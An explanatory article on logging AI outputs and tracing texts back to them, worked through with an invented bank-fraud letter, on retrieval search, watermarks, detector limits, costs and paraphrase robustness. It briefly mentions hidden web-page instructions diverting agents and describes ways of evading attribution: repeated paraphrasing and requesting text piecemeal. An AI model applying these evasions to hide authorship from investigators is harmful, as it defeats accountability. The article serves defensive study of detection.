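# Keeping and searching AI outputs to trace misuse and investigate incidents

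## What an output log is and which questions it can answer

An output log is a stored record of what an artificial intelligence (AI) model produced. It usually also contains the prompt (the text the model responded to), the time, and the account that sent the request. Most people use models such as ChatGPT or Claude over the internet, and the company that controls the computers running the model can keep a copy of the prompts and outputs. A company that runs a model and serves it to others is a provider. A deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or work, such as an insurer with a chatbot on its website. Deployers can also keep their own logs.

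Providers keep logs partly to catch abuse. OpenAI says it needs its "abuse monitoring logs" to enforce its usage policies, and these logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automatic safety checks. A log can also help trace a text to its source. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes and tests a way to do this. The provider stores every output, and when somebody submits a text of unknown origin, a program searches the store for the closest match. The largest test used a store of 15 million outputs.

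The wider purpose is accountability, which here means being able to establish afterwards what happened and who answers for it.

### One request, from prompt to answer

An invented case shows what a log can contain. On 20 March a customer walks into a bank with a 310-word letter that carries the bank's logo. It asks the customer to move all their savings into a "holding account" while the bank repairs a security fault. Neither the fault nor the account exists. The bank's fraud team suspects that an AI model wrote the letter, which makes it a candidate text, meaning a text whose origin someone wants to establish.

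The bank does not know that on 3 March a fraudster signed up with a small firm that sells a correspondence assistant to businesses. The firm is a deployer, and the model behind its assistant belongs to a provider. The assistant is an agent, a system that pursues a task over several steps and uses tools. Its tools are an address search and a print-and-post service.

The fraudster types a request. The firm's software adds its standing instructions (the system prompt) before the request and sends both to the provider, using the firm's access key. An automatic classifier checks the text for signs of harm. The model then generates reasoning text and a request to run the address search. The firm's software runs the search and returns the result. The model writes the letter, a classifier checks it, and the assistant orders the printing. Either company could record the following along the way.

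| Field | Entry in the invented case | Who is placed to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:12 | Both |
| Account | The firm's access key; the firm's user no. 2208 | Provider has the key, deployer has both |
| Identifiers | One for the conversation, one for each response | Both |
| Model version | The name requested and the exact version that answered | Both |
| Prompt | System prompt plus the fraudster's request | Both |
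| Output | The 310-word letter | Both |
| Safety flags | "Fraud, low severity" | Provider, or a deployer with its own classifier |
| Reasoning text | A plan to find addresses before writing | Provider; deployer if the provider passes it on |
| Tool calls | An address search with 40 results; an order for 40 letters | Deployer; provider sees what passes through the model |

The model version has two parts because a general name can stand for a dated release. For example, a request for "gpt-4" may reach "gpt-4-0613". OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, includes this example and lists the fields an application should record when it calls a model. These include the conversation identifier, the number of tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) and the reason the model stopped. For agents, OpenTelemetry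 adds an identifier, a name and a version.

The list also includes prompts and outputs, but the convention leaves them out by default because they are sensitive and often large. A developer can choose to log them, or keep the text in separate storage with its own access controls and put only a reference in the log. A company can therefore log every request without having a copy of the letter.

Safety flags come from the classifiers. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, describes classifiers that sort prompts and outputs into categories of harm and give each a severity level. A second system then uses those results to look for recurring patterns of misuse. A flag is an automated classification made at the time of the request, and the log keeps it even if it was wrong. In the invented case, the classifier raised a low-severity flag.

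An agent's log is longer than a chatbot's because one request can set off many steps. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend recording inputs and outputs separately for the model, the filters, and the code that connects the model to its tools. They also recommend logging outside material such as web pages, because a page can contain hidden instructions that divert the agent from its task. They want reasoning text logged too, but caution that it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

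*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that logging systems for agents commonly keep inputs, outputs, timings and costs. Fewer keep reasoning text or the permissions under which an agent acted. According to the survey, this is because software can observe inputs and outputs directly, but someone has to design the agent to expose its reasoning and attach the relevant permission to each action. If nobody did, an analyst can only infer the missing part. Similarly, when agents exchange messages, a record at each end does not establish that the two belong together unless the log also preserves the link between them.

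### Four questions

People may search a log to find out whether a system produced a particular text, who asked for it, what the system did, or how often the same thing has happened. The bank has reason to ask all four questions, and each requires different log fields and a different kind of search.

**Did this system produce this text?** The bank has the text of the letter and a rough idea of its date, but no account or other identifier. The provider therefore has to compare the letter with its stored outputs. To do this, it needs either the outputs themselves or something computed from them, such as an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers). The fraudster may have changed a name or reworded a paragraph before printing the letter, so the provider searches for the closest match rather than an exact copy. The comparison doesn't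 use account details, and the date only reduces the number of outputs to search.

**Who asked for it?** Once the provider has found a matching record, it only has to read the account field. In the bank's case, that field contains the correspondence firm's access key, and the provider may never have had the fraudster's name. The firm has to use the response identifier, or failing that the exact time, to look up which of its users made the request. This leads to user no. 2208 and whatever the firm knows about this user, such as an email address and perhaps a payment card. Both companies must have kept their records, with a common identifier to link them.

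An account name also doesn't prove who was using the account, since people share and steal passwords. No field in the log can settle the question of judgement about whether the fraudster alone should answer for the letter, or also the firm that let an unknown new user post 40 letters in a bank's name.

**What did the system do?** The investigator may start from an order number at the printing service and never see the letter's text. To answer this question, they need every record with the same conversation identifier, in order of time. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve agents, argues for describing such an incident as a trajectory, a series of steps that ends in the harmful state. The paper also considers how much freedom the agent had at each step, because a user may approve every action or let the agent run unattended.

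For the bank's letter, the sequence would help establish whether the fraudster supplied the 40 addresses or the assistant found them, and whether anyone confirmed the print order. In the scheme of Ezell and colleagues, outside material helps identify causes in the agent's surroundings, such as a planted instruction, while records from the connecting code help identify faults in the system's design. Reasoning text, outputs and actions help with both, and with errors in how the agent handled the task. A log with the final letter but no tool calls would show where the letter came from, but not how the incident happened.

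**How often has it happened?** The bank has one letter and wants to know whether there are 3 others or 3,000. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and other bodies, distinguishes patterns in one message, in one whole transcript, and in a population of transcripts. Frequency is a pattern in a population, so it can't be determined from a single record. Measuring it requires the same fields in every record, and ordinary records as well as suspicious ones, since a log of flagged conversations alone gives a count but not a rate.

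It also requires a definition of "the same thing" that a program can apply. In the guide's worked example, researchers wanted to find refusals in 1,247 transcripts of models attempting hacking exercises. They first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which found a few cases but missed others because the models refused in many different words. Similarly, a bank that searched for "holding account" would miss letters that said "safe account" instead. The alternative is to have another model read the transcripts and sort them by meaning.

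Some misuse is visible only across many outputs. If forty accounts each request one letter, each request might pass for ordinary correspondence. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says more generally that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, whereas the company's existing safety checks for customers whose data it does not keep examine each interaction separately.

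### Watermarks and statistical detectors

Logs are one of three main ways to connect a text with an AI system, and the other two work on the text itself.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider puts into the wording as the model writes. A model generates one token at a time, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that a secret key and the few preceding tokens seed a random-number generator, which gives each candidate token a score. The model is then more likely to choose tokens with favourable scores. No single choice looks odd, but over a few hundred tokens the favoured ones appear more often than they would in ordinary text. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores to check for this pattern.

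A long text therefore carries more evidence than a short one, and a text that gave the model real freedom of choice carries more than a list of dates. Editing weakens the pattern. *Watermarking* (2026) reports both effects for SynthID-Text, Google's watermark. SynthID-Text generally uses a window of four tokens, and its evaluation included about 20 million live responses from Gemini. Because the pattern arises when the model chooses a token, settings that govern the choice can disturb it. Anthropic, the provider of Claude, warns that outputs from several of its older models may not reliably carry the watermark when a customer changes those settings.

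Text watermarks were becoming standard during 2026. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would use one (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*). OpenAI followed with a plan for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, starting in Europe, where the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text machine-identifiable (Sharma, 2026, *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*). But *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that the detection services in use return only a yes or a no. With a yes, the bank would know which provider to approach, but not who had asked for the letter or when.

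A statistical detector needs no preparation by the provider. It scores a text and labels it AI-written if the score is above a chosen threshold. Some detectors use probabilities. DetectGPT, for example, makes small changes to a passage and compares how likely the original and altered versions are under a language model, because AI-written text tends to be clearly more likely than its altered versions. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. OpenAI built one with text from 34 models and withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

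Detectors of this kind have a theoretical ceiling, which Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, set out in their survey of the field. Let AUROC be the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, and let *TV* measure how far the two kinds of writing differ as populations, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). Then

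$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + TV - \frac{TV^2}{2}$$

The best possible detector ranks the pair correctly 68% of the time when *TV* is 0.2, and 50% of the time, no better than chance, when *TV* is 0. This limit rises if the detector has more text from the same source, so it is higher for a year of someone's posts than for one letter.

Krishna and colleagues point out that this bound does not apply to a search through stored outputs. The search compares the letter with what the model produced, so it makes no difference how human the prose sounds, and the text needs no hidden pattern or tell-tale style. The search does need a record that somebody made in advance and kept. If the fraudster ran an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on a home computer, the provider never had a copy. If the correspondence firm had a contract for zero data retention, under which the provider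 does not keep prompts or outputs after answering, the provider has nothing to compare with the letter. Otherwise, whether the provider still has the output depends on the retention period, which is how long it keeps a log before deleting it. OpenAI's default for business customers is up to 30 days. If the log is kept for the full 30 days, the bank, which received the letter on day 17, would have 13 days left to ask.

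## How a copied text is found among stored outputs

If the bank in the invented case asks in time, the provider must search everything its model wrote that month for the 310-word letter, a method called retrieval-based attribution.

Krishna and colleagues describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Each time the model answers, the provider runs the output through an encoder, a program that turns a text into an embedding.
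2. The provider adds the embedding to a database that outsiders cannot read.
3. When somebody submits a candidate text, the same encoder turns it into an embedding.
4. A program compares this embedding with every stored one and keeps the highest similarity.
5. If the highest similarity is above a threshold, the program reports a match.

The last two steps fit into one formula. The program reports a match if

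$$\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,N\}} \frac{\mathbf{y}'\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}{|\mathbf{y}'|\,|\mathbf{y}_i|} > T$$

Here $\mathbf{y}'$ is the candidate's embedding, $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the embedding of stored output $i$, and $N$ is the number of stored outputs. The dot in the numerator means multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding the results. The bars denote an embedding's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The "max" keeps only the best match, and $T$ is the threshold.

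The highest score is enough for a yes-or-no answer. To find out who asked for the text, the provider also needs the $i$ that produced this score, which identifies the matching record.

An unaltered copy always scores 1, because the encoder gives identical texts identical embeddings. Rewriting lowers the score. Krishna and colleagues used P-SP, an encoder trained on paraphrases. To interpret its scores, they ran it on novels that exist in several English translations. Two translations of the same paragraph scored 0.76 on average, and two random paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09.

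The provider has to choose $T$ by experiment. A lower threshold catches more rewritten text but also flags more text that people wrote themselves. With a watermark, the provider can use statistics to estimate how often a given threshold will raise a false alarm. Krishna and colleagues know of no similar way to estimate this for retrieval, so they ran human-written texts through the search and set $T$ where it flagged 1% of them. The provider would have to repeat this as the log grows, because adding outputs can raise a text's highest score but never lower it.

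### Three ways to compare texts

Embeddings are one option. A provider can also compare fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the text, or it can compare the words themselves. Suppose that a log holds only three sentences:

- A: "Move your savings to the holding account today."
- B: "Your savings account pays interest every month."
- C: "The branch closes early on Friday."

The candidate text is "Transfer your money into the safe account today", which is a rewording of A.

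**Fingerprints.** A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, such as 32 bytes. The provider can keep the code and delete the text, and an identical text will produce the same code later. *Identifiers of AI-generated material*, an early Anthropic statement, mentions hash functions as a possible way to document generated text. But changing a single letter gives a completely different code, so the candidate matches none of the three sentences.

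A version that tolerates small edits computes a code for every run of a few words. If the fraudster had only replaced "holding" with "safe" in sentence A, three of its six three-word runs would have stayed the same. This method can also find a copied paragraph inside a longer document. But the candidate here shares no three-word run with any stored sentence.

**Words.** BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks stored texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. For a query $q$ and a stored text $d$, the score is

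$$\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words $w$ in the query. The count $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the stored text, $|d|$ is the length of that text in words, and $L$ is the average length of the texts in the log. The setting $k_1$, commonly 1.2, limits how much a repeated word can add to the score, and $b$, commonly 0.75, controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long texts.

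$\text{IDF}(w)$ gives rarer words more weight. A common version is $\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\right)$, where $n$ of the $N$ stored texts contain the word. "Today" occurs in one of the three sentences and has a weight of 0.98, while "your", "the" and "account" each occur in two and have a weight of 0.47. Sentence A contains all four words and scores 2.26. Sentence B scores 0.94 and sentence C scores 0.50.

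These scores have no fixed maximum and tend to be higher for longer queries, so a single threshold would not work for all texts. Krishna and colleagues therefore used BM25 only to pick the best match, then rescored that match by word overlap, which runs from 0 to 1. The overlap is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. For the candidate and sentence A, this is 8/16, or 0.50.

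**Embeddings.** A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the candidate be (4, 3, 0), A (3, 4, 0), B (3, 0, 4) and C (0, 0, 5). Each vector has length 5, so the similarity between the candidate and A is (12 + 12 + 0)/(5 × 5), or 0.96.

| Stored sentence | Shared three-word runs | BM25 score | Cosine similarity (invented embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|
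| A (holding account) | 0 of 6 | 2.26 | 0.96 |
| B (interest) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| C (branch hours) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With $T$ at 0.75, the embedding search would report A as a match, because a good encoder gives "transfer your money" and "move your savings" similar embeddings even though they share only one word. But texts that two people write about the same thing can also have similar embeddings.

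In tests by Krishna and colleagues, BM25, which scores matching words, found more paraphrased text than P-SP, which compares embeddings. A likely reason is that names, figures and technical terms tend to stay the same when text is rewritten. They note that the most effective search systems combine both kinds of score, which seems sensible for a provider too.

### Indexes that avoid comparing everything

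Krishna and colleagues compared each candidate with every stored output. The number of comparisons therefore grows in proportion to the size of the log, and a large provider would want to skip most of them.

This is easy for BM25. For each word, the provider keeps a list of the outputs that contain it, like the index of a book. The program then scores only the outputs on the lists for the candidate's words. Very common words have enormous lists but add little to the score, so the program can leave them until last or ignore them.

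Embeddings have no words to look up, so software such as FAISS, a widely used library, can build an approximate nearest-neighbour index instead. One design sorts the embeddings into clusters in advance and records the centre of each. If a log has a billion embeddings in 30,000 clusters, the program compares the candidate with the 30,000 centres, then with the roughly 670,000 embeddings in the 20 nearest clusters. That makes about 700,000 comparisons, while a full search would need about 1,400 times as many. Another common design links each embedding to its neighbours, and the program follows the links towards the candidate.

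However, the closest match may be in a cluster that the program did not search. The program then returns a weaker match, or none above the threshold. Searching more clusters reduces this risk but takes longer.

This error can make the program miss a match, but it can't add a false one as long as the program computes exact similarities for the embeddings it checks, because the highest score it finds can't exceed the true highest score. In the clustered design, the missed matches are rewritten texts, since an exact copy's embedding leads to the same cluster as the stored original. Many indexes also compress the embeddings to save memory. This makes the similarities approximate, so the index can also cause false matches unless the program rechecks the best results against the full embeddings.

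*DETree* (2025), a paper on detecting text that people and AI models wrote together, instead uses clustering to reduce the number of entries in the database. This works for a detector that only has to identify what kind of author wrote a text. A provider that wants to trace a text to an account can't merge its records this way, because a merged entry no longer belongs to any one request.

### What the search costs

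In 2023 Krishna and colleagues estimated how much storage and search time ChatGPT's outputs would need. They assumed 500 tokens of output for each of 2 billion monthly visits, which makes a trillion tokens a month, or about 5 terabytes of text, enough to fit on a portable hard disk. A search through 15 million outputs took one second on a 14-core processor like that of a good laptop, so searching 2 billion would take about 130 seconds.

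Use of ChatGPT has grown a lot since then. In July 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day, or 75 billion a month. The table repeats the calculation with that number, again assuming 500 tokens per answer. It also includes embeddings, which the original estimate left out, and assumes each one has 1,024 four-byte numbers.

| | 2023 estimate | With July 2025 usage |
|---|---|---|
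| Outputs a month | 2 billion | 75 billion |
| Text | 5 TB | 190 TB |
| Embeddings | 8 TB | 310 TB |
| Full search on one 14-core processor | 130 seconds | 83 minutes |

The embeddings take up more room than the text, because 500 tokens come to about 2,500 bytes and an embedding of this size to about 4,100. Using one byte instead of four for each number would shrink the embeddings from 310 TB to 77 TB. Even without compression, the text and embeddings together would fit on 21 hard disks of 24 TB, before backups. For comparison, Krishna and colleagues put Google's search index at more than 100,000 TB. A thousand such processors, each searching its own share of the log, would finish in about five seconds even without an index.

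He, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *SEFD*, argue that storing every response takes too much space and computing power, and that libraries like FAISS help but still scale poorly. But their system is meant for settings such as forums and question-and-answer sites, where the detector's operator would have to build the collection from scratch. A provider that already keeps outputs to monitor abuse pays only for the index and the searches. These are cheap compared with running the model, so cost does not look like a serious obstacle for ordinary chat.

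If an agent takes 200 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and tool results, the log of one run has 400,000 tokens, or 2 megabytes, 800 times as much as a chat answer. Ten million such runs a day would add 600 TB a month, three times the text from all the chats in the table.

That total is right only if the log records each step once. But a model usually receives the whole history again at every step, so a log that saves each request in full would store the early steps up to 200 times. The run would then take up about 200 megabytes instead of 2, and the monthly total would rise to 60,000 TB. A provider can avoid this by saving only what is new at each step, with a reference to the rest. It can also limit the search index to text the agent sent or published, such as emails, posts and letters, because a candidate text is unlikely to come from anywhere else.

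Cost and request limits restrict what outsiders can test. Krishna and colleagues calculated that collecting a billion ChatGPT answers would cost about $1 million and take a long time, because the service limits how fast users can send requests. They concluded that probably only a provider could run an experiment that large, using its own log.

### Refinements

The simplest improvement is to limit the search to a period. A teacher who suspects a student can search only the week of the assignment. At the July 2025 rate, a full search on one processor would take 83 minutes for a month of outputs, 19 minutes for a week, and under three minutes for a day. Searching fewer outputs also reduces the chance of a false match. However, if the period is wrong, the search will miss the true record. In the bank's case, the letter arrived 17 days after the model wrote it, so a search of the week before it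 arrived would have failed.

Re-ranking uses two passes. A fast method such as BM25 selects perhaps the 100 closest matches among the outputs, and a slower model then compares each of them closely with the candidate. The provider can run a much better comparison on 100 texts than on 75 billion. But the slower model can't recover an output that the fast pass left out.

Krishna and colleagues also suggest training the encoder for this task, which they had not tried. Training would pull together the embeddings of a stored output and an altered version of it, such as a paraphrase, and push apart the embeddings of a model's and a person's continuations of the same text. The encoder would then learn to distinguish a rewording from an independent text on the same subject, which a general-purpose encoder may not do well because it isn't trained for it.

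To evade the search, the fraudster could ask for the letter one paragraph at a time, each time pasting in what the model had written so far. The log would then hold four short outputs, none of which closely resembles the whole letter. The search can still find the letter if the provider indexes each prompt together with its output, because the last prompt contains the first three paragraphs and the last output is the fourth. This would also return texts that people wrote themselves and pasted in for proofreading, so the provider would need to record which words came from the user.

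Retrieval also combines well with other detectors. The system by He and colleagues keeps only a small pool of AI-written texts and adjusts the score of an ordinary detector according to the best match in that pool:

$$s = \frac{s_{\text{det}}}{\left(1+10^{-\lambda_1}-s_{\text{sim}}\right)^{1/\lambda_2}}$$

$s_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's score, $s_{\text{sim}}$ is the highest cosine similarity, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are settings. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 2$, a perfect match multiplies the detector's score by about 3.2, while a similarity of 0 leaves it almost unchanged. The formula works this way because a close match is strong evidence, but the lack of one means little when the pool is small. The system adds a text to the pool when the detector and the similarity search give conflicting results. For example, if the detector scores a text as AI-written and the pool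 has nothing like it, the text joins the pool and can help catch later paraphrases.

### Searches that need no provider's log

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply the same arithmetic to other collections of text. *FAID* (2025) stores embeddings of labelled examples and of new texts its detector processes in use, so that the detector can adapt to unfamiliar models.

*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) generates its own text for comparison. To check a peer review of a scientific paper, the researchers ask a model to review the same paper, then flag the suspected review if the cosine similarity between the two is above a threshold. This works because the paper under review largely determines what the model was asked. Checking the bank's letter this way would require guessing the fraudster's prompt.

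*SearchLLM* (Nguyen-Son, Dao and Zettsu, 2026) describes a program that detects text taken from the web and reworded by a model. The program uses a search engine to find the probable source. If the text is almost identical to the source, the program classifies it as human-written. Otherwise, it has a model paraphrase the source and checks whether the text is more similar to the paraphrase than to the source. If the similarity is higher by as little as 0.01, the program classifies the text as AI-written. The rule for near-copies assumes that a person wrote the web page, which becomes less safe to assume each year.

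These methods need no cooperation from a provider and can help establish that a model was involved, but they can't identify the account that was used, because the match isn't linked to any record of the request.

### Who can use such a search

At least one provider has built a similar search for its own use. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes "internal reverse-image and audio search tools" that can trace videos back to Sora, the video generator that OpenAI closed in April 2026. OpenAI says the tools build on earlier ones for ChatGPT's images and have "high accuracy", but gives no figure. It doesn't explain how they work, but the formula above also applies to pictures and sound if the encoder can turn them into embeddings.

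No provider is known to have let outsiders search its stored text outputs. Companies' checking tools instead look for marks inside the file or text. Anyone can upload an image or audio file to OpenAI's verification page, which checks for a watermark or signed information about the file's origin, according to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images*. For text, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 2026) describes watermark detection offered first to researchers. Anthropic limits its watermark detection to a private preview for eligible organisations, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reported that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, said he was "disappointed" that the public lacked effective detection tools.

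European rules give providers little reason to go further. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the AI Act's marking rules. It requires them to provide a tool that outsiders can use to detect their marks, but makes fingerprinting and logging optional. It suggests logging for text and fingerprinting for sound and images, and states that neither is sufficient alone. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, notes that the first draft required both fingerprinting and logging "where necessary".

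The final code also limits any such log to output data and explicitly creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A provider that based its search on this part of the code could therefore find the bank's letter if the model wrote it in one piece, but could not index prompts to find a letter that the fraudster had assembled paragraph by paragraph.

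## How well the search works after a text is rewritten

An exact copy always scores 1, but text that somebody has changed is harder to find. Most of the evidence on how often the search finds changed text comes from experiments that Krishna and colleagues ran in 2023 with their own rewriting program.

### The first tests

The program, DIPPER, is a language model with 11 billion parameters that rewrites whole paragraphs while keeping roughly the same meaning. The researchers trained it on English translations of foreign novels, treating two translations of the same paragraph as paraphrases of each other, which gave them 6.3 million training pairs. One setting controls how many words change (at 20, roughly a fifth of them), and the other controls how much the content moves around. For the heaviest rewriting in the experiments, the researchers set both to 60.

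The researchers took 3,000 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and had GPT2-XL, OPT-13B and GPT-3.5 write long answers. They stored the answers, rewrote each one once with DIPPER, and searched for the rewritten versions. They set the threshold so that the search flagged 1% of the answers people had written to the same questions. This is a demanding standard, because those answers are more likely to resemble a stored output than human texts on other subjects are. The table shows how many of the most heavily rewritten answers each method found.

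| Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, 3,000 outputs from the same model | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Embeddings, 3,000 outputs from the same model | 87.7% | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| BM25, 9,000 outputs from all three models | 95.2% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Embeddings, 9,000 outputs from all three models | 75.4% | 76.4% | 84.6% |
| BM25, 3,000 outputs plus 43,000 shared chatbot answers | 97.5% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
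| Watermark | 55.8% | 51.4% | Not tested |
| OpenAI's classifier | 32.7% | 21.6% | 38.1% |
| DetectGPT | 7.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

In a second experiment, which the paper reports in an appendix, the search worked much worse on GPT-3.5's text. The models continued two sentences from a Wikipedia article. After the heaviest rewriting, BM25 found 98.0% of GPT2-XL's passages and 95.3% of OPT-13B's, but only 37.4% of GPT-3.5's. Embeddings found 49.5% of GPT-3.5's passages.

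The likely cause is that GPT-3.5 had learned Wikipedia well. If it continued even a few dozen of the 3,000 articles in nearly the original words, those real articles would closely match the log, and the researchers would have to set a very high threshold to keep false positives at 1%. The results with the larger log fit this explanation. Adding the other two models' outputs left GPT-3.5's figure at 37.4%, while adding GPT-3.5's outputs helped lower GPT2-XL's from 98.0% to 78.7%. DIPPER also changed GPT-3.5's passages more. Of these, 88% stayed as close to the original as two human translations of a novel are on average, compared with 94% for GPT2-XL.

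GPT-3.5 was the most capable of the three models, so this result may be a better guide to current systems than the 98% for GPT2-XL. The detection rate also depends on what people ask the model to write. With the same model, rewriter and search method, the rate was 96% for answers to questions and 37% for encyclopedia text.

### Why matching words beat comparing meanings

Even at DIPPER's heaviest setting, about 40% of the words should survive, often including names and numbers. These tend to be rare words, which BM25 gives the most weight. Other researchers put one news passage through DIPPER five times. At the start of the original, a charity called Prison Link Cymru "had 1,099 referrals in 2015-16". By the fifth version, the charity was making the referrals instead of receiving them, but its name, the number and the year were still there.

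Newer models also tend to keep numbers unchanged when they rewrite a text. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in tracing AI-written scientific papers to the articles they copied from. When the organisers read some of the generated papers, they noticed unusually many numbers that matched the sources. They think this is because language models treat numbers as hard facts and rarely alter them.

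The detection rate also depends on the similarity threshold, which must be high enough to avoid matching human answers to outputs in the log. Two people who explain why most boats are white will give similar reasons in many different words, so their answers have similar embeddings. When the log grew to 9,000 outputs, it held three answers to every question, and a human answer was more likely to be close in meaning to one of them. The threshold for embeddings therefore had to rise, and the detection rate for GPT2-XL fell by 12 points. With BM25, which compares words, it fell by less than 3 points.

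P-SP is a simple encoder that averages the embeddings of the words in a text, and a better one might close part of the gap. But BM25 has performed well against newer encoders on related tasks. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from a company's documents, found that BM25 scored 10 to 12 points higher than an embedding search even after the researchers reworded the questions. In the plagiarism contest, one team's embedding search placed 43% of the true sources among its first ten results. Adding BM25 to the same encoder raised this to 61%.

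### Larger logs and shorter texts

A log of 3,000 outputs is tiny, so Krishna and colleagues ran a more realistic test on two collections of 15 million passages each, written by a model called T5-XXL. One collection imitated books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and the other imitated Wikipedia. They rewrote 2,000 passages with DIPPER and searched for them with BM25, again at a false positive rate of 1%.

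| Stored outputs | Book passages found | Wikipedia-style passages found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| 15 million | 97.3% | 80.4% |

Wikipedia articles probably resemble each other by chance more often than passages from novels do. Thousands of articles about villages, footballers or beetles share the same pattern and vocabulary, so a real article about one village will resemble some stored passage about another. As the log grows, the closest match becomes more similar, so the threshold has to rise and more of the rewritten passages fall below it. A passage from a novel has its own characters and events, so a larger log adds few similar passages. The bank's letter is probably more like a Wikipedia article, since banks send many similar letters.

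Nobody has published a test with a billion stored outputs, so the estimates here are a crude extrapolation from smaller tests. Each time the log doubled in size, the share of rewritten passages found fell by about 0.26 percentage points for books and 2.5 for Wikipedia. ChatGPT produces an estimated 75 billion outputs a month, 5,000 times as many as the largest test used, or a little over 12 doublings. If the losses continued at the same rate, a search of a month's outputs would find 94% of the rewritten book passages but only 50% of the Wikipedia ones. Limiting the search to one day's outputs would raise the Wikipedia figure to about 62%.

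The true figures could be better or worse, because two measurements don't establish a trend and a real log mixes many kinds of text. Krishna and colleagues are optimistic, partly because BM25 is a basic method that nobody had tuned for this purpose.

The length of the candidate text had a larger effect than the size of the log. In a log of 2 million outputs, BM25 found fewer than a quarter of the rewritten passages when the researchers searched with only the first 20 tokens. The detection rate rose quickly with longer excerpts and began to level off at about 50 tokens. A very short text contains too few distinctive words, so many stored outputs match it about equally well. The bank's 310-word letter is long enough to avoid this problem, but a typical text message is too short.

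### Rewriting the same text several times

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had DIPPER rewrite its own output repeatedly. The survey by Ghosal and colleagues cites their result as a 75% drop in the search's accuracy after five rounds.

That number comes from a small experiment in an early version of the paper. The researchers stored 100 news passages and labelled them as AI outputs. The search found all of them after one round of rewriting and 25% after five. For a later version, they used 1,000 AI passages and 1,000 human ones, each about 300 tokens long, and reported that accuracy fell from 100% to below 60%.

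These two results may be closer than they look. The accuracy in the larger test may also count human passages that the search correctly did not flag. In that case, a search that found a quarter of the AI passages and flagged 1% of the human ones would score 62%. If accuracy counts only AI passages, the search found more than twice the share it found in the small test.

The larger disagreement is about whether a text keeps its meaning after DIPPER has rewritten it five times. Krishna and colleagues considered repeated rewriting but rejected it because they expected the meaning to drift too far. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that quality declines only slightly in many cases. Ghosal and colleagues leave the question open because a search could fail either when the rewriting has destroyed the original meaning or when the program has failed to recognise a good paraphrase.

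Both groups asked people to rate DIPPER's rewriting on the same five-point scale. A 5 meant the two texts were roughly equivalent, a 4 meant they differed only in minor facts, and a 2 meant they shared only a topic.

| Rewriting by DIPPER | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues, one round, word setting 20 | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Krishna and colleagues, one round, word setting 60 | 70.0% | 1.7% |
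| Sadasivan and colleagues, one round | 70.2% | 0.0% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues, five rounds | 61.4% | 17.5% |

Sadasivan and colleagues summarise their ratings as 70% high quality, but this is an average over all five rounds, and the search did worst on the fifth. By then, about one passage in six had kept little more than its topic. In some of their examples, rewriting changed important facts. Surgeons who removed a boy's appendix in one original passage removed "a large primary cancer and five smaller growths" in the rewritten version. The ratings are noisy, however, because the share of passages rated 4 or 5 rose from 63% after three rounds to 80% after four, which can't reflect a real improvement in rewritten text.

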